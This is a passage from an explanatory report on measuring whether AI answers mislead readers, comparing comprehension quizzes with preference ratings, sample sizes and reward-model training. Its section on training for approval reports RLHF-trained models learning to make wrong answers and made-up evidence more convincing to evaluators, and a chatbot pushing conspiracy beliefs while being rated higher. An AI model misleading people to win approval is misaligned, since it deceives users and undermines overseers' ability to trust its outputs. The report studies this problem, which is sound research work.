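Some questions can also be reused for many prompts with small changes. *Effects of Consumer Testimonials* (Hastak and Mazis, 2004) asked whether people who read about satisfied customers expect new users to get similar results. That question suits almost any product. The question about the supplement's ingredients would work for most remedies that researchers have compared with a placebo. Test publishers take this further and use software to fill in question templates. The National Academies cite an estimate that building such a system pays off only above 173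 to 247 questions in one narrow subject area. It would therefore not be worth building for a handful of supplement prompts, but it might be for thousands of questions about medical trials.

### Filling gaps instead of answering questions

Software can also make a test without questions by removing words from a sentence for readers to fill in. *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires* (Forcada, Scarton and colleagues, 2018) compared this with an ordinary quiz as a way to measure how well people could understand German documents from machine translations into English.

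The study used 36 documents and four translation systems. Thirty people took the quiz, each reading six documents and answering three to five questions about each. Another 60 people took a gap-filling test. For every document, software took one important sentence from a professional translation and removed some of its words, which people then tried to restore using the machine translation as a hint. Each person did one problem for each of the 36 documents, taking about a minute per problem. Everyone received a £10 gift certificate, which works out at £1.67 per document for the quiz and 28 pence per gap problem. The gap test didn't require anyone to write questions or mark answers by hand, but it did require a professional translation of each document.

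Both tests put the same system last, and they disagreed about which was best:

| Translation system | Quiz score | Gaps filled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 75% | 59% |
| Bing | 71% | 62% |
| Systran | 68% | 57% |
| The researchers' own basic system | 59% | 55% |

Most of these differences are too small to trust. The gap fillers varied so much that the ranges for the four systems largely overlapped. When Forcada and colleagues looked at individual documents instead of overall averages, the two tests agreed poorly. They suggest this is partly because only one person took the quiz for each version of a document, and partly because the gaps tested a single sentence. Whatever the cause, the poor agreement is a serious weakness for a developer, since a training label has to be right about a particular answer.

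The quiz in this study was an easy standard to match because about 79% of its questions asked for facts stated in the text. Only 9% required readers to combine the text with what they knew about the world, which is the kind of inference that false implications depend on. Gap fillers did no better with the whole translated document than with just the matching sentence. This suggests that they worked from nearby words, whereas the rosy answer misleads because of what the whole text leaves out.

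Suppose the software takes the sentence "People who took the placebo also fell asleep 15 minutes faster" from the full answer and removes "faster". Someone who has read only the rosy answer will fill the gap correctly, because that answer uses the same phrase about the supplement. The reader also learns about the placebo group from the test itself. Removing "no" from "The supplement worked no better than a placebo" would make a better test, but the software in this study skipped very common words, and lists of such words usually include "no". A person could choose the gap by hand, but they would first have to foresee the misreading, and by then writing an ordinary question would take hardly any longer.

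## How many readers does a dependable label need?

It takes about 80 readers to estimate one answer's false-belief rate to within ten percentage points, and nearly 600 to show that an answer that misleads 30% of readers is worse than one that misleads 20%. One reader per answer is often enough to train a reward model, because the model learns from many answers at once.

### The margin of error for one answer

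Suppose 30% of the people who might read an answer would come away with the false belief. A developer who quizzes a random sample of them will rarely see exactly 30%. The standard error measures the typical miss, where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ the number of readers:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For a margin of ten points, the developer sets $1.96 \times SE$ equal to 0.10 and solves for $n$:

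$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.10^2} \approx 80.7$$

A margin of ten points takes 81 readers, and halving it to five takes about four times as many, 323. With 30 readers the margin is 16 points, so an observed rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 46%.

The formula assumes that the readers are a random sample of the people the developer cares about and answer independently. Adding readers reduces only the error due to chance. If experienced online participants are harder to mislead than the public, a label based on 10,000 of them will be precise but will understate how often the text misleads the public.

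### Telling two answers apart

Comparing two answers takes more people, because both rates are uncertain. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of readers per answer is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

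A pairwise preference needs only one group of people, whose votes the developer compares with an even split. If a true share $p$ of raters prefer one answer, the number of comparisons is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

| What the developer wants to know | People needed |
|---|---|
| A false-belief rate near 30%, to within 10 points | 81 |
| The same rate, to within 5 points | 323 |
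| Whether 30% differs from 20% | about 290 per answer, 580 in all |
| Whether 50% differs from 20% | about 36 per answer, 72 in all |
| Whether a 65% preference differs from an even split | about 85 |

(Some textbooks use a slightly more cautious formula for two rates, which gives 294 and 39 readers per answer.)

The number of readers needed depends far more on the size of the difference than on the kind of label. In the supplement example, a dozen readers per answer would usually be enough to detect the gap between 58% and 10%, though the formula is rough for such small groups. Confirming the 63% preference for the rosy answer would take about 114 comparisons.

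### What control readers add

Subtracting the control readers' rate also brings in their sampling error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a} + \frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}$$

Here $a$ stands for the people who read the answer and $c$ for the controls. With 100 people in each group, the rosy answer's rate of 58% has a margin of 10 points, but the 36 points of added false belief have a margin of 13. The full answer's score was −12 points, with a margin of 10, so the data barely show that it corrected any false beliefs. If the rates are near 30% and 20%, a 10-point margin on the difference requires 143 readers and 143 controls.

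Sharing the controls saves most of this expense. Suppose a developer tests 20 answers to one prompt with 100 readers each. Separate control groups of the same size would require 2,000 more people, while one shared group of 100 would give every answer the same margin of error. Enlarging the shared group is worthwhile because each added person makes all 20 scores more precise. If readers and controls cost the same and their rates are similar, the most efficient control group for $k$ answers is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as one reading group, or about 450 people here. At 30 seconds each and $20 an hour, they would cost $75, compared with $2,200 for 2,000 readings of article-length answers.

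Answers that share a control group also share any error in its rate. If that rate happens to come out five points too low, all 20 answers look five points worse than they are, which distorts any comparison with answers to another prompt.

### Six questions to one reader

A developer with 81 readers and six questions has 486 responses, but they don't carry as much information as 486 people answering one question each. A careless reader tends to get several questions wrong, and a reader who knows about clinical trials tends to get several right. Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if one person's responses are no more alike than different people's and 1 if they are identical. For $m$ questions per reader, the variance of the average is larger than with independent responses by a factor called the design effect:

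$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With six questions per reader and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 5 \times 0.2 = 2$, so the 486 responses are worth 243 independent ones, or three per reader. Each added question contributes less than the one before. At this correlation, even a hundred questions would be worth fewer than five independent responses per reader.

Those extra responses help only if the score is an average over all the questions. If the developer wants to know how many people think the supplement beat placebo, 81 readers provide 81 responses about that belief, however many other questions they answer.

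The same thing happens when one person reads many answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with real ratings of how toxic social media comments were. The same group of people had rated all 20 comments in each batch. The researchers resampled these ratings to create two artificial models, one that matched the human raters and one with 30% of its ratings changed at random. They then looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to tell which model was better.

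The researchers found that 500 ratings were enough on seven of their eight measures when they ignored the batches, but that those seven needed 1,000 to 2,500 when they kept the batches together. If the design effect explains the whole increase, batches of 20 imply a correlation of about 0.05 to 0.21 between ratings in the same batch. That range is approximate because the researchers tried only a few budget sizes.

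The loss is smaller when every reader sees answers from both systems, on different topics. A careless reader then lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels out in the comparison. In either design, the developer should calculate margins of error from the variation between readers, or fit a statistical model that includes reader effects, instead of treating every response as if it came from a different person.

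### A preference vote and a quiz on the same systems

Soós and colleagues used both kinds of label to compare two systems that write science news, one fine-tuned on articles that did well with their simulated reader and one that wrote a draft and then revised it. People who saw two articles side by side, with the scientific abstract, preferred the fine-tuned system's article in 87.0% of comparisons. The 95% interval runs from 79.0% to 92.2%, which corresponds to about 100 comparisons.

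The quiz covered 20 topics, with 640 readings in all, or about 16 per article. Its results were much closer:

| Measure | Revising system | Fine-tuned system | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% | – |
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | 0.032 |
| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | 0.695 |
| Normalized gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.048 |

Raw gain is the score after reading minus the score before. Normalized gain divides this by the most the reader could have gained, so a reader who goes from three correct answers to five on a six-question quiz has a normalized gain of two thirds.

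The preference result is more than seven standard errors from an even split. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between readers and topics, the difference in normalized gain was 0.060, with a standard error of 0.024, so the quiz result is only 2.5 standard errors from zero. The quiz would need more than 5,000 readings to match the strength of the preference result, if the 100 comparisons were independent.

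The result seems weak mainly because people learned almost the same amount from both systems. The interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.11, so even at the top end the fine-tuned system closed only about a tenth more of the gap in readers' knowledge, and a larger difference is unlikely. The quiz is also noisy: judging from the standard error, single readings vary by about 0.29, nearly five times the difference between the systems.

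The two gain measures disagree partly because of the starting scores. Readers of the fine-tuned system's articles scored 1.4 points higher before reading anything, presumably by chance, and subtracting this initial difference removes more than half of the 2.6-point difference after reading. Normalized gain gives more weight to people who already knew a lot. For someone who starts with five correct answers out of six, getting the last question right raises the normalized gain from 0 to 1 but the raw gain by only a sixth. With one *p*-value just under 0.05 and the other near 0.7, the evidence that readers learned more from the fine-tuned system's articles is modest.

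Readers learned only a little more from the articles that 87% of people preferred. This is possible because a pairwise choice records which article is better, not by how much. If two articles differ only in that one contains an invented quotation, nearly everyone who has the abstract at hand will choose the other, while quiz readers learn the same facts from both. People most often gave accuracy as the reason for their choice, in 47 of 76 valid responses. The quiz readers never saw the abstract, and their scores had little room to differ because both groups got more than 85% of the questions right.

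Both systems were meant to report the same findings faithfully, so their readers ended up with similar beliefs. An answer that leaves out the placebo group could produce a much larger gap in beliefs, which a quiz would need few readers to detect. This one comparison is therefore not enough reason to plan on 5,000 readings for every belief-based label.

### Certifying an answer or a model

A developer may need to vouch for one particular answer, such as a standard reply that millions of people will see when they ask about a medicine. Testing other answers can't replace testing that one, so the developer needs the full sample sizes given above.

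Even if none of 30 readers gives the false answer, the true rate could be close to 10%, because a rate of 9.5% would still produce no false answers from 30 readers 5% of the time. When none of $n$ readers gives the false answer, this upper limit is about $3/n$. Showing that an answer misleads fewer than 1% of people therefore takes about 300 readers, with none of them misled.

Certifying a whole model is a different problem, because the developer wants the average false-belief rate over many answers. Let the true rates of different answers vary with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and let readers of the same answer vary with variance $\sigma_w^2$. With $N$ answers on different prompts and $K$ readers for each, the variance of the estimated average is

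$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

For a fixed number of readings $NK$, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as $N$ grows. Suppose the average rate is 30% and the rates for individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. If 600 people each read a different answer, the standard error of the average is 1.9 points. If there are only 20 answers and 30 people read each one, it is 4.8 points.

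Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, found the same advantage when they simulated preference votes between two text-writing systems. The simulated workers chose the better system's text about 61% of the time. Identifying the better system with 99.9% probability took 338 labels on average with one random worker per pair of texts, and 866 with majority votes among seven workers.

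Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that 5 to 10 ratings per item are often too few, and that on a fixed budget as many as 100 can be best. They were testing how closely a model's ratings match people's ratings of each item, which requires a good estimate for every item. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues needed fewer ratings per item because they only had to identify the overall winner. A developer who wants a model's average false-belief rate should therefore spread readers across many answers, but one who wants to know which answers are misleading needs many readers for each answer.

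Spreading readers over new prompts also means paying for more questions. If a question set costs $c_q$ and a reading costs $c_r$, the most efficient number of readers per prompt is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_r} \times \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

With $193 for a shared question set, $1.10 per reading and the same variances as before, this gives about 27 readers per prompt. The developer can have the model answer the prompt 27 times and give each reader a different answer.

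### Training a reward model

Training a reward model doesn't require knowing the false-belief rate of any one answer, because the model has to learn what misleading answers have in common so that it can score new ones. Suppose its training data includes a thousand health answers that mention an improvement but no comparison group, each with one reader's response. Some of those readers weren't misled, and others would have held the false belief anyway, but the reward model can still learn that such answers tend to leave people with false beliefs.

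Training pairs can be accurate even with only one reader per answer. If one person reads the rosy answer and another reads the full answer, and the developer counts only whether each gives the false response, the two results will match 44% of the time. The developer can discard those ties. In 93% of the remaining pairs, the rosy answer correctly comes out worse. For two answers that lead 30% and 20% of readers to the false response, ties rise to 62%, and only 63% of the remaining pairs rank the answers correctly.

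Reward models can learn from labels that noisy, given enough of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this on 300,000 comparisons, with random noise that flipped 33.6% of the labels. The scaling trend seen with clean labels still appeared, though it was slightly less regular. The theory behind the study predicts the same trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons.

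Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out how a model's error depends on the number of items $n$ and the number of labelers per item $m$. If the model trains on every individual label and its assumptions about how people label are right, the variance of its error is proportional to $1/(nm)$, so only the total number of labels matters. If the developer first merges each item's labels by majority vote, the variance shrinks more slowly, as $1/(n\sqrt{m})$. When the model's assumptions are wrong, majority voting keeps that rate, but training on every label gives only $1/n$, so extra labelers per item no longer help.

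These rates favor one label per item. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the developer could buy one label for each of 10,000 items or ten for each of 1,000. The second plan gives the same variance as the first in the best case, about three times as much with majority voting, and ten times as much if the model trains on every label under wrong assumptions. This result comes from a simplified mathematical model in which all labelers apply the same underlying rule and new items are free. For quizzes, new answers to an existing prompt are nearly free, since a language model can write as many as the developer wants and they share a question set.

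Developers who collect several responses per answer should avoid majority votes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes them as standard practice for preferences, but with quiz responses they hide how many readers were misled. An answer that misled 58% of readers gets the same "misleading" label as one that misled 95%. Developers should instead train on each response separately, or on the share of readers who were misled. With few labels per item, separate responses may work best. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared three ways of training on individual labels with training on their average, at four numbers of annotators, and the individual labels did better in all 12 cases.

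Extra readers per answer help, but each one adds less than the last. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a language model to predict how 100 people had divided over whether one sentence follows from another, a judgment similar to drawing a conclusion from an answer. Training on labels from 10 people per item gave 87–95% of the improvement in matching the overall split. Learning which items divide people took labels from 20 to 50 people per item. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same money on new items would have helped more.

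Collecting more noisy labels does not make up for bad ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved results, while adding carefully selected pairs improved them steadily. Random errors by individual readers average out over a large training set, but a wrong answer key misleads the reward model in the same direction every time. Money saved by not using repeat readers may be better spent on checking questions. If each misleading answer misleads in a different way, the reward model has no pattern to learn, and with one reader per answer the labels are mostly noise.

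### Sending readers where they are needed

A developer doesn't have to fix the number of readers in advance. Suppose an answer passes only if fewer than 20% of readers hold the false belief. If 12 of the first 20 readers hold it, the true rate is almost certainly above the limit, and the answer has failed. If 4 of the 20 hold it, the observed rate is exactly at the limit, and the developer needs more readers. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, a 2014 paper, takes a similar approach by calculating which item would gain most from the next label.

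*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divided repeated ratings among items in proportion to how much each item's ratings varied, and achieved the same worst-case error with almost half as many ratings. The raters were language models scoring answers. The reduction is probably smaller for yes/no quiz responses, because their variance never exceeds 0.25. If half the answers have a false-belief rate of 50% and the other half 10%, dividing readers in proportion to variance requires about a third fewer readers.

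Stopping early can also save money. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) collected labels on each image until it reached a set level of confidence, with a cap of five labels, and labeled about 23–50% more images for the same money. That method is meant to find one correct label per image, but in a quiz, disagreement between readers is part of the result, so the developer should stop when the rate is clearly above or below a limit, not when most readers agree.

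Researchers can't always predict which answers would benefit from extra readers. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) studied people's labels for the emotions in conversations. The second extra vote on an utterance improved predictions of another rater's label only about a third as much as the first. Directing votes to particular utterances worked better than dividing them evenly on two datasets, but not on a third, where the available information didn't show which utterances would benefit.

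Adaptive plans also need stricter statistics. A developer who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every reader, and stops as soon as it clears the limit, will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for a misleading result. The developer can instead plan two or three checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each, or use intervals that stay valid however often they are checked. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops such intervals for projects that combine language models' judgments with human ones. Combining the two may also reduce the number of people needed, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a sample-size formula for the reduction.

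## What do quizzes reveal that preferences miss?

Readers can rate two texts about equally and still learn more from one of them, as Guo and colleagues found with medical summaries. Far fewer experiments have measured whether true but selective statements leave people with false beliefs.

### Equal ratings, unequal understanding

For each of 50 abstracts, Guo and colleagues compared a plain-language summary written by a person with six written by GPT-4, each from a different prompt. One prompt set no particular goal, four each asked for a single quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), and the last asked for all four.

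None of the 150 readers had medical training or graduate-level biology courses. All seven versions had the same three comprehension questions, which asked why the study described in the text was done, how it was done and what it found. Llama 3 wrote the questions because GPT-4 might have favored its own text, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each reader saw one version and also rated it from 1 to 5 for simplicity, coherence, informativeness, faithfulness and useful background.

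The ratings differed little between versions. No GPT-4 summary scored significantly higher than the human-written one on any of the five scales, and only the version meant to be informative scored significantly lower, on background. Yet people who read the human-written summaries answered significantly more questions correctly. Standard readability formulas, which are based on features like sentence and word length, contradicted the quiz results by scoring all six GPT-4 versions as easier to read.

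This result has several possible weaknesses. Readers could still see the summary while they answered, and the human-written summaries were the shortest, so the answers may have been quicker to find in them. Guo and colleagues also don't specify which text Llama 3 used to write the questions. If it used the human-written summary, that version had an unfair advantage. Finally, the ratings were not pairwise preferences. Someone who sees only one summary has nothing to compare it with, so a side-by-side choice might have revealed a difference that the 1-to-5 scales missed.

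### What the ratings did pick up

Ratings were somewhat informative about comprehension. Guo and colleagues estimated how quiz accuracy changed with each rating, allowing for differences between readers and between abstracts. In the 459 responses that passed their strict filter, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase in accuracy of 0.037 (for simplicity) to 0.048 (for faithfulness), on a scale from 0 to 1. In the full set of 1,346 responses, the increases were 0.026 to 0.040. All five ratings were significant predictors in both sets.

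These effects are small. On a three-question quiz, 0.048 amounts to one more correct answer for every seven readers. Judging from the width of the confidence intervals, any one rating explains only about 1–2% of the variation in quiz scores. Some of that weakness comes from the quiz, because three questions measure a person's understanding only crudely and lucky guesses would make the link look weaker than it is.

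Ratings predicted comprehension but missed the advantage of the human-written summaries, probably because ratings reflect more than comprehension. Readers who can't follow a summary rate it lower and also answer more questions wrong, which produces the correlation. But smooth writing like GPT-4's can raise a rating without helping anyone answer a question.

Ratings, the cheaper label, can therefore help a developer weed out confusing answers. Collecting more of them will average out individual quirks, but not a liking for smooth prose that most raters share. Ratings are probably safest for comparing answers in a similar style. Before relying on them to compare different models or kinds of writing, the developer should quiz readers on a sample of answers to check that the higher-rated ones also leave people better informed.

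Readers also weren't good judges of their own knowledge. Those who called themselves experts on a topic had the lowest quiz accuracy and tended to spend less time on the task. Few of them could have been experts, since the study excluded anyone with medical training.

### When ratings and quizzes agree

In *Translating Legalese*, Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024) gave 120 people summaries of five US Supreme Court decisions each. For each decision, people read either a summary by legal professionals or one that GPT-4 wrote at a seventh-grade reading level. Readers of the GPT-4 summaries identified the decision's direction correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 74% for all readers combined and 50% for guessing. They were also more likely to find the summary clear and suitably detailed, and to say they would share it with a friend.

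Here the cheaper label, reader preference, would have picked the same winner as the quiz. A readability formula put GPT-4's summaries within reach of 13-to-15-year-olds and the professionals' at the level of university graduates, and people can usually tell when a text is too hard for them. They are much worse at noticing when it leaves something out.

The quiz in this study wouldn't have caught a one-sided summary. GPT-4 had instructions to persuade readers to agree with the court, but the questions covered only the area of law and what the court had decided. A reader could get both right and still come away believing that the other side had no serious arguments.

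### Scores that need no readers

Software can score a text at almost no cost. ROUGE and BLEU, two common scores, count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, and BERTScore compares meaning instead of exact wording. Soós and colleagues compared such scores with how much people learned from 40 generated news articles, two on each of 20 topics. The rank correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that ranking the articles by score gives the same order as ranking them by how much people learned.

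A language model acting as a judge did no better at predicting learning. Its ratings of accuracy had a correlation of 0.29 with learning, and the correlations for clarity, relevance and completeness were all below 0.1. The judge also had the quiz questions and estimated how many of them a reader could answer from each article, but this estimate had a correlation of only 0.17 with learning. When shown the two articles on each topic, the judge preferred the same one as the majority of people on only 11 of the 20 topics.

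Forty articles are too few to show that these scores are useless. Every 95% interval includes zero, but some also include fairly strong correlations. The interval for the best score, a version of ROUGE, runs from −0.06 to 0.62. People also learned nearly the same amount from both systems, which left little difference for any score to predict.

Guo and colleagues got better results with QAEval, a program that writes questions from a reference text and checks whether another program can find the answers in the summary. QAEval predicted readers' accuracy about as well as a human rating did, with a coefficient of 0.039, while the coefficients for ROUGE and BLEU were close to zero.

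Word overlap would be a poor guide for the sleep supplement, because the rosy answer could contain wording copied from the trial report. QAEval might do better if its questions came from the report, since it could detect that the placebo result was missing. It still couldn't estimate how many people would draw the wrong conclusion.

### Training a model to win approval

The difference between approval and truth matters more once a developer trains on approval, because the model can learn to seem right without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now old. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model against a reward model built from people's judgments.)

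In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments and another with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. In the other task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people tend to check code.

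People then judged the outputs of the models from before and after this training, on 250 questions per task. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Correct judgments earned more money. The training barely improved the share of correct outputs, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them, and their judgments got worse:

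| Training setup | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preference reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The right-hand column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The change doesn't seem to be because the evaluators tried less hard, since they used the full three minutes on passages for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Both models sometimes quoted the passage selectively.

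*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that an estimated 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the passage. Under these conditions, a model can only learn to make its answers sound right.

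Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general preference reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the model in the other two setups. They did find that about a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

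The figures in the table are poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does, because a developer would normally let the model read the text it is asked about. But a judge without the source is quite realistic, since someone comparing two answers about a sleep supplement is unlikely to have the trial report open. The corrected experiment suggests that giving the judge the source may solve much of the problem. A quiz does something similar by putting the facts into the answer key.

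### False beliefs from true statements

Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers, and readers in Guo and colleagues' study missed facts. Neither study tested whether anyone had formed a false belief from true sentences.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

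The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards that was free to lie. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People rated the chatbot that misled them higher, scoring its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for quality, against 3.84 for the one that argued against the theory. They also found it more informative and more collaborative, and considered the two about equally unbiased. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the chatbot that misled people. The difference in ratings may partly reflect the choice of topics, since people had picked theories they half believed and the chatbot arguing against the theory had to contradict them.

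In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theory, belief still rose by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 for the same model without that instruction. This suggests that mostly true claims can push people toward a false belief, though false claims may account for some of the rise. The automated fact-check still rated 5.9% of the model's claims as false, which is roughly seven false claims for every ten conversations, at about 12 checkable claims per conversation.

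Judges often disagree about which statements are misleading, which is a problem for the simpler approach of having them mark such statements directly. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders tried to get people to choose a wrong answer. Of all the categories they marked, judges agreed least about which statements were technically true but misleading, with a score of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, the odds of successful persuasion were 1.58 times as high when a conversation contained such statements, after accounting for the other tactics the judges had marked. But persuaders nearly always combined them with false statements. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations had misleading statements and no false ones, so we can't tell from these experiments how well misleading statements work alone.

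One-sided explanations can also make wrong answers more believable. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers among the AI answers that people accepted as correct. This share was lowest when the explanation covered both the strengths and the weaknesses of the answer. The measure is close to a false-belief rate, but the false belief here is that a wrong answer is correct.

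In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models six facts about a decision, three favorable and three unfavorable, all true in the scenario. The models summarized the facts once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrollment. They rarely dropped the unfavorable facts. Even in the worst case, the shift toward favorable facts was equivalent to about one fact in every 11 summaries. More often, the models moved favorable facts nearer the start or chose kinder words, such as calling a cost "just $8,900". Blunt omissions like the one in the rosy answer may therefore be less common than a slanted tone, at least when there are only six facts to include.

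Giannouris and colleagues scored the summaries but didn't test readers, so it isn't clear whether the word "just" changes what anyone believes. None of these experiments used only true texts and collected both quiz answers about the facts and preferences between the texts. The JANUS scenarios would suit such a test. One group would take a quiz after reading the neutral summary, a second would take it after reading the slanted one, and a third would read both and choose the one they prefer. Detecting a rise in the false-belief rate from 20% to 30% would take about 580 quiz readers, who could be spread across all 160 scenarios, at roughly four per scenario.

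## Do language models playing readers score like people?

A language model could take that quiz 580 times in a few minutes, but it gets nearly everything right even when told to answer like an ordinary reader. Researchers have found ways to lower simulated readers' scores to human levels, but the simulated readers still tend to make mistakes on different questions and texts than people do.

### Fifth-graders and models told to act like them

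*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The pupils gave 71,789 responses to 750 questions about 156 texts. Each pupil read about seven texts in a 45-minute session, choosing each one from a random pair. Almost 90% of the questions asked for information in the text, and the rest required pupils to connect several parts of the text or evaluate it.

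The researchers split the 80 school classes in half. One half, with 1,198 pupils, was the standard for the models to match. Comparing the other half with it showed how much two groups of real children differ.

Each model received a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. It asked the model to simulate a Norwegian fifth-grader and answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and it added that the student might not always answer correctly. The model then answered the same questions as each of the 1,198 pupils. The pupils averaged 68.7% correct, and the models averaged 95.6% to 98.5%:

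| Who answered | Average score | Distance from the pupils' spread of scores | Correlation with pupils on question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 0.679 | 0.24 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 | 0.29 |
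| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 | 0.26 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 | 0.25 |

Writing the instructions in Norwegian lowered the scores of the two models tested by only 0.3 points.

### Why guessing came closer than any model

The distance in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how little two distributions overlap. Let $P$ be the share of pupils at each score, $Q$ the share of simulated pupils, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

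$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum P \log_2\frac{P}{M} + \frac{1}{2}\sum Q \log_2\frac{Q}{M}$$

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. An invented example with three score bands shows how guessers can beat a model:

| Group | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores | Distance from pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| Guessers | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.24 |
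| Model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.61 |

The guessers do badly, but many of them fall in the same bands as real pupils, while every simulated pupil falls in a band with few real pupils.

In the Norwegian data, luck alone spreads out the guessers' scores. Each pupil answered about 30 questions. If all questions were equally hard, guessers with a 38% chance of answering each one correctly would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with about 3 points for a model that is right 97% of the time. The models' scores therefore cluster near 100%, while the luckier guessers' scores overlap with those of the weaker pupils.

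Guessing simulates the pupils better by divergence, but not by average score. The models averaged 27 to 30 points above the pupils, slightly closer than the guessers, who averaged 31 points below. The divergence does not reflect this because it ignores how far apart two sets of scores are if they don't overlap.

Guessing also matched the pupils better on which questions were hard, probably because of the question formats. A guess is right half the time on a true/false question, but less often on a question with several checkboxes, where every box must be right. Pupils also found the checkbox questions hardest.

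### Why the models score too well

A persona prompt changes how a model answers but does not remove anything it has learned. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that four older models endorsed 8% to 24% of popular psychology myths, compared with 51% and 63% in two sets of human results. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a highly capable model to act as someone who knows only part of a subject. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), seven simulators built on three models stayed within 14 points of a perfect score in algebra, whatever ability level the researchers assigned to the simulated student.

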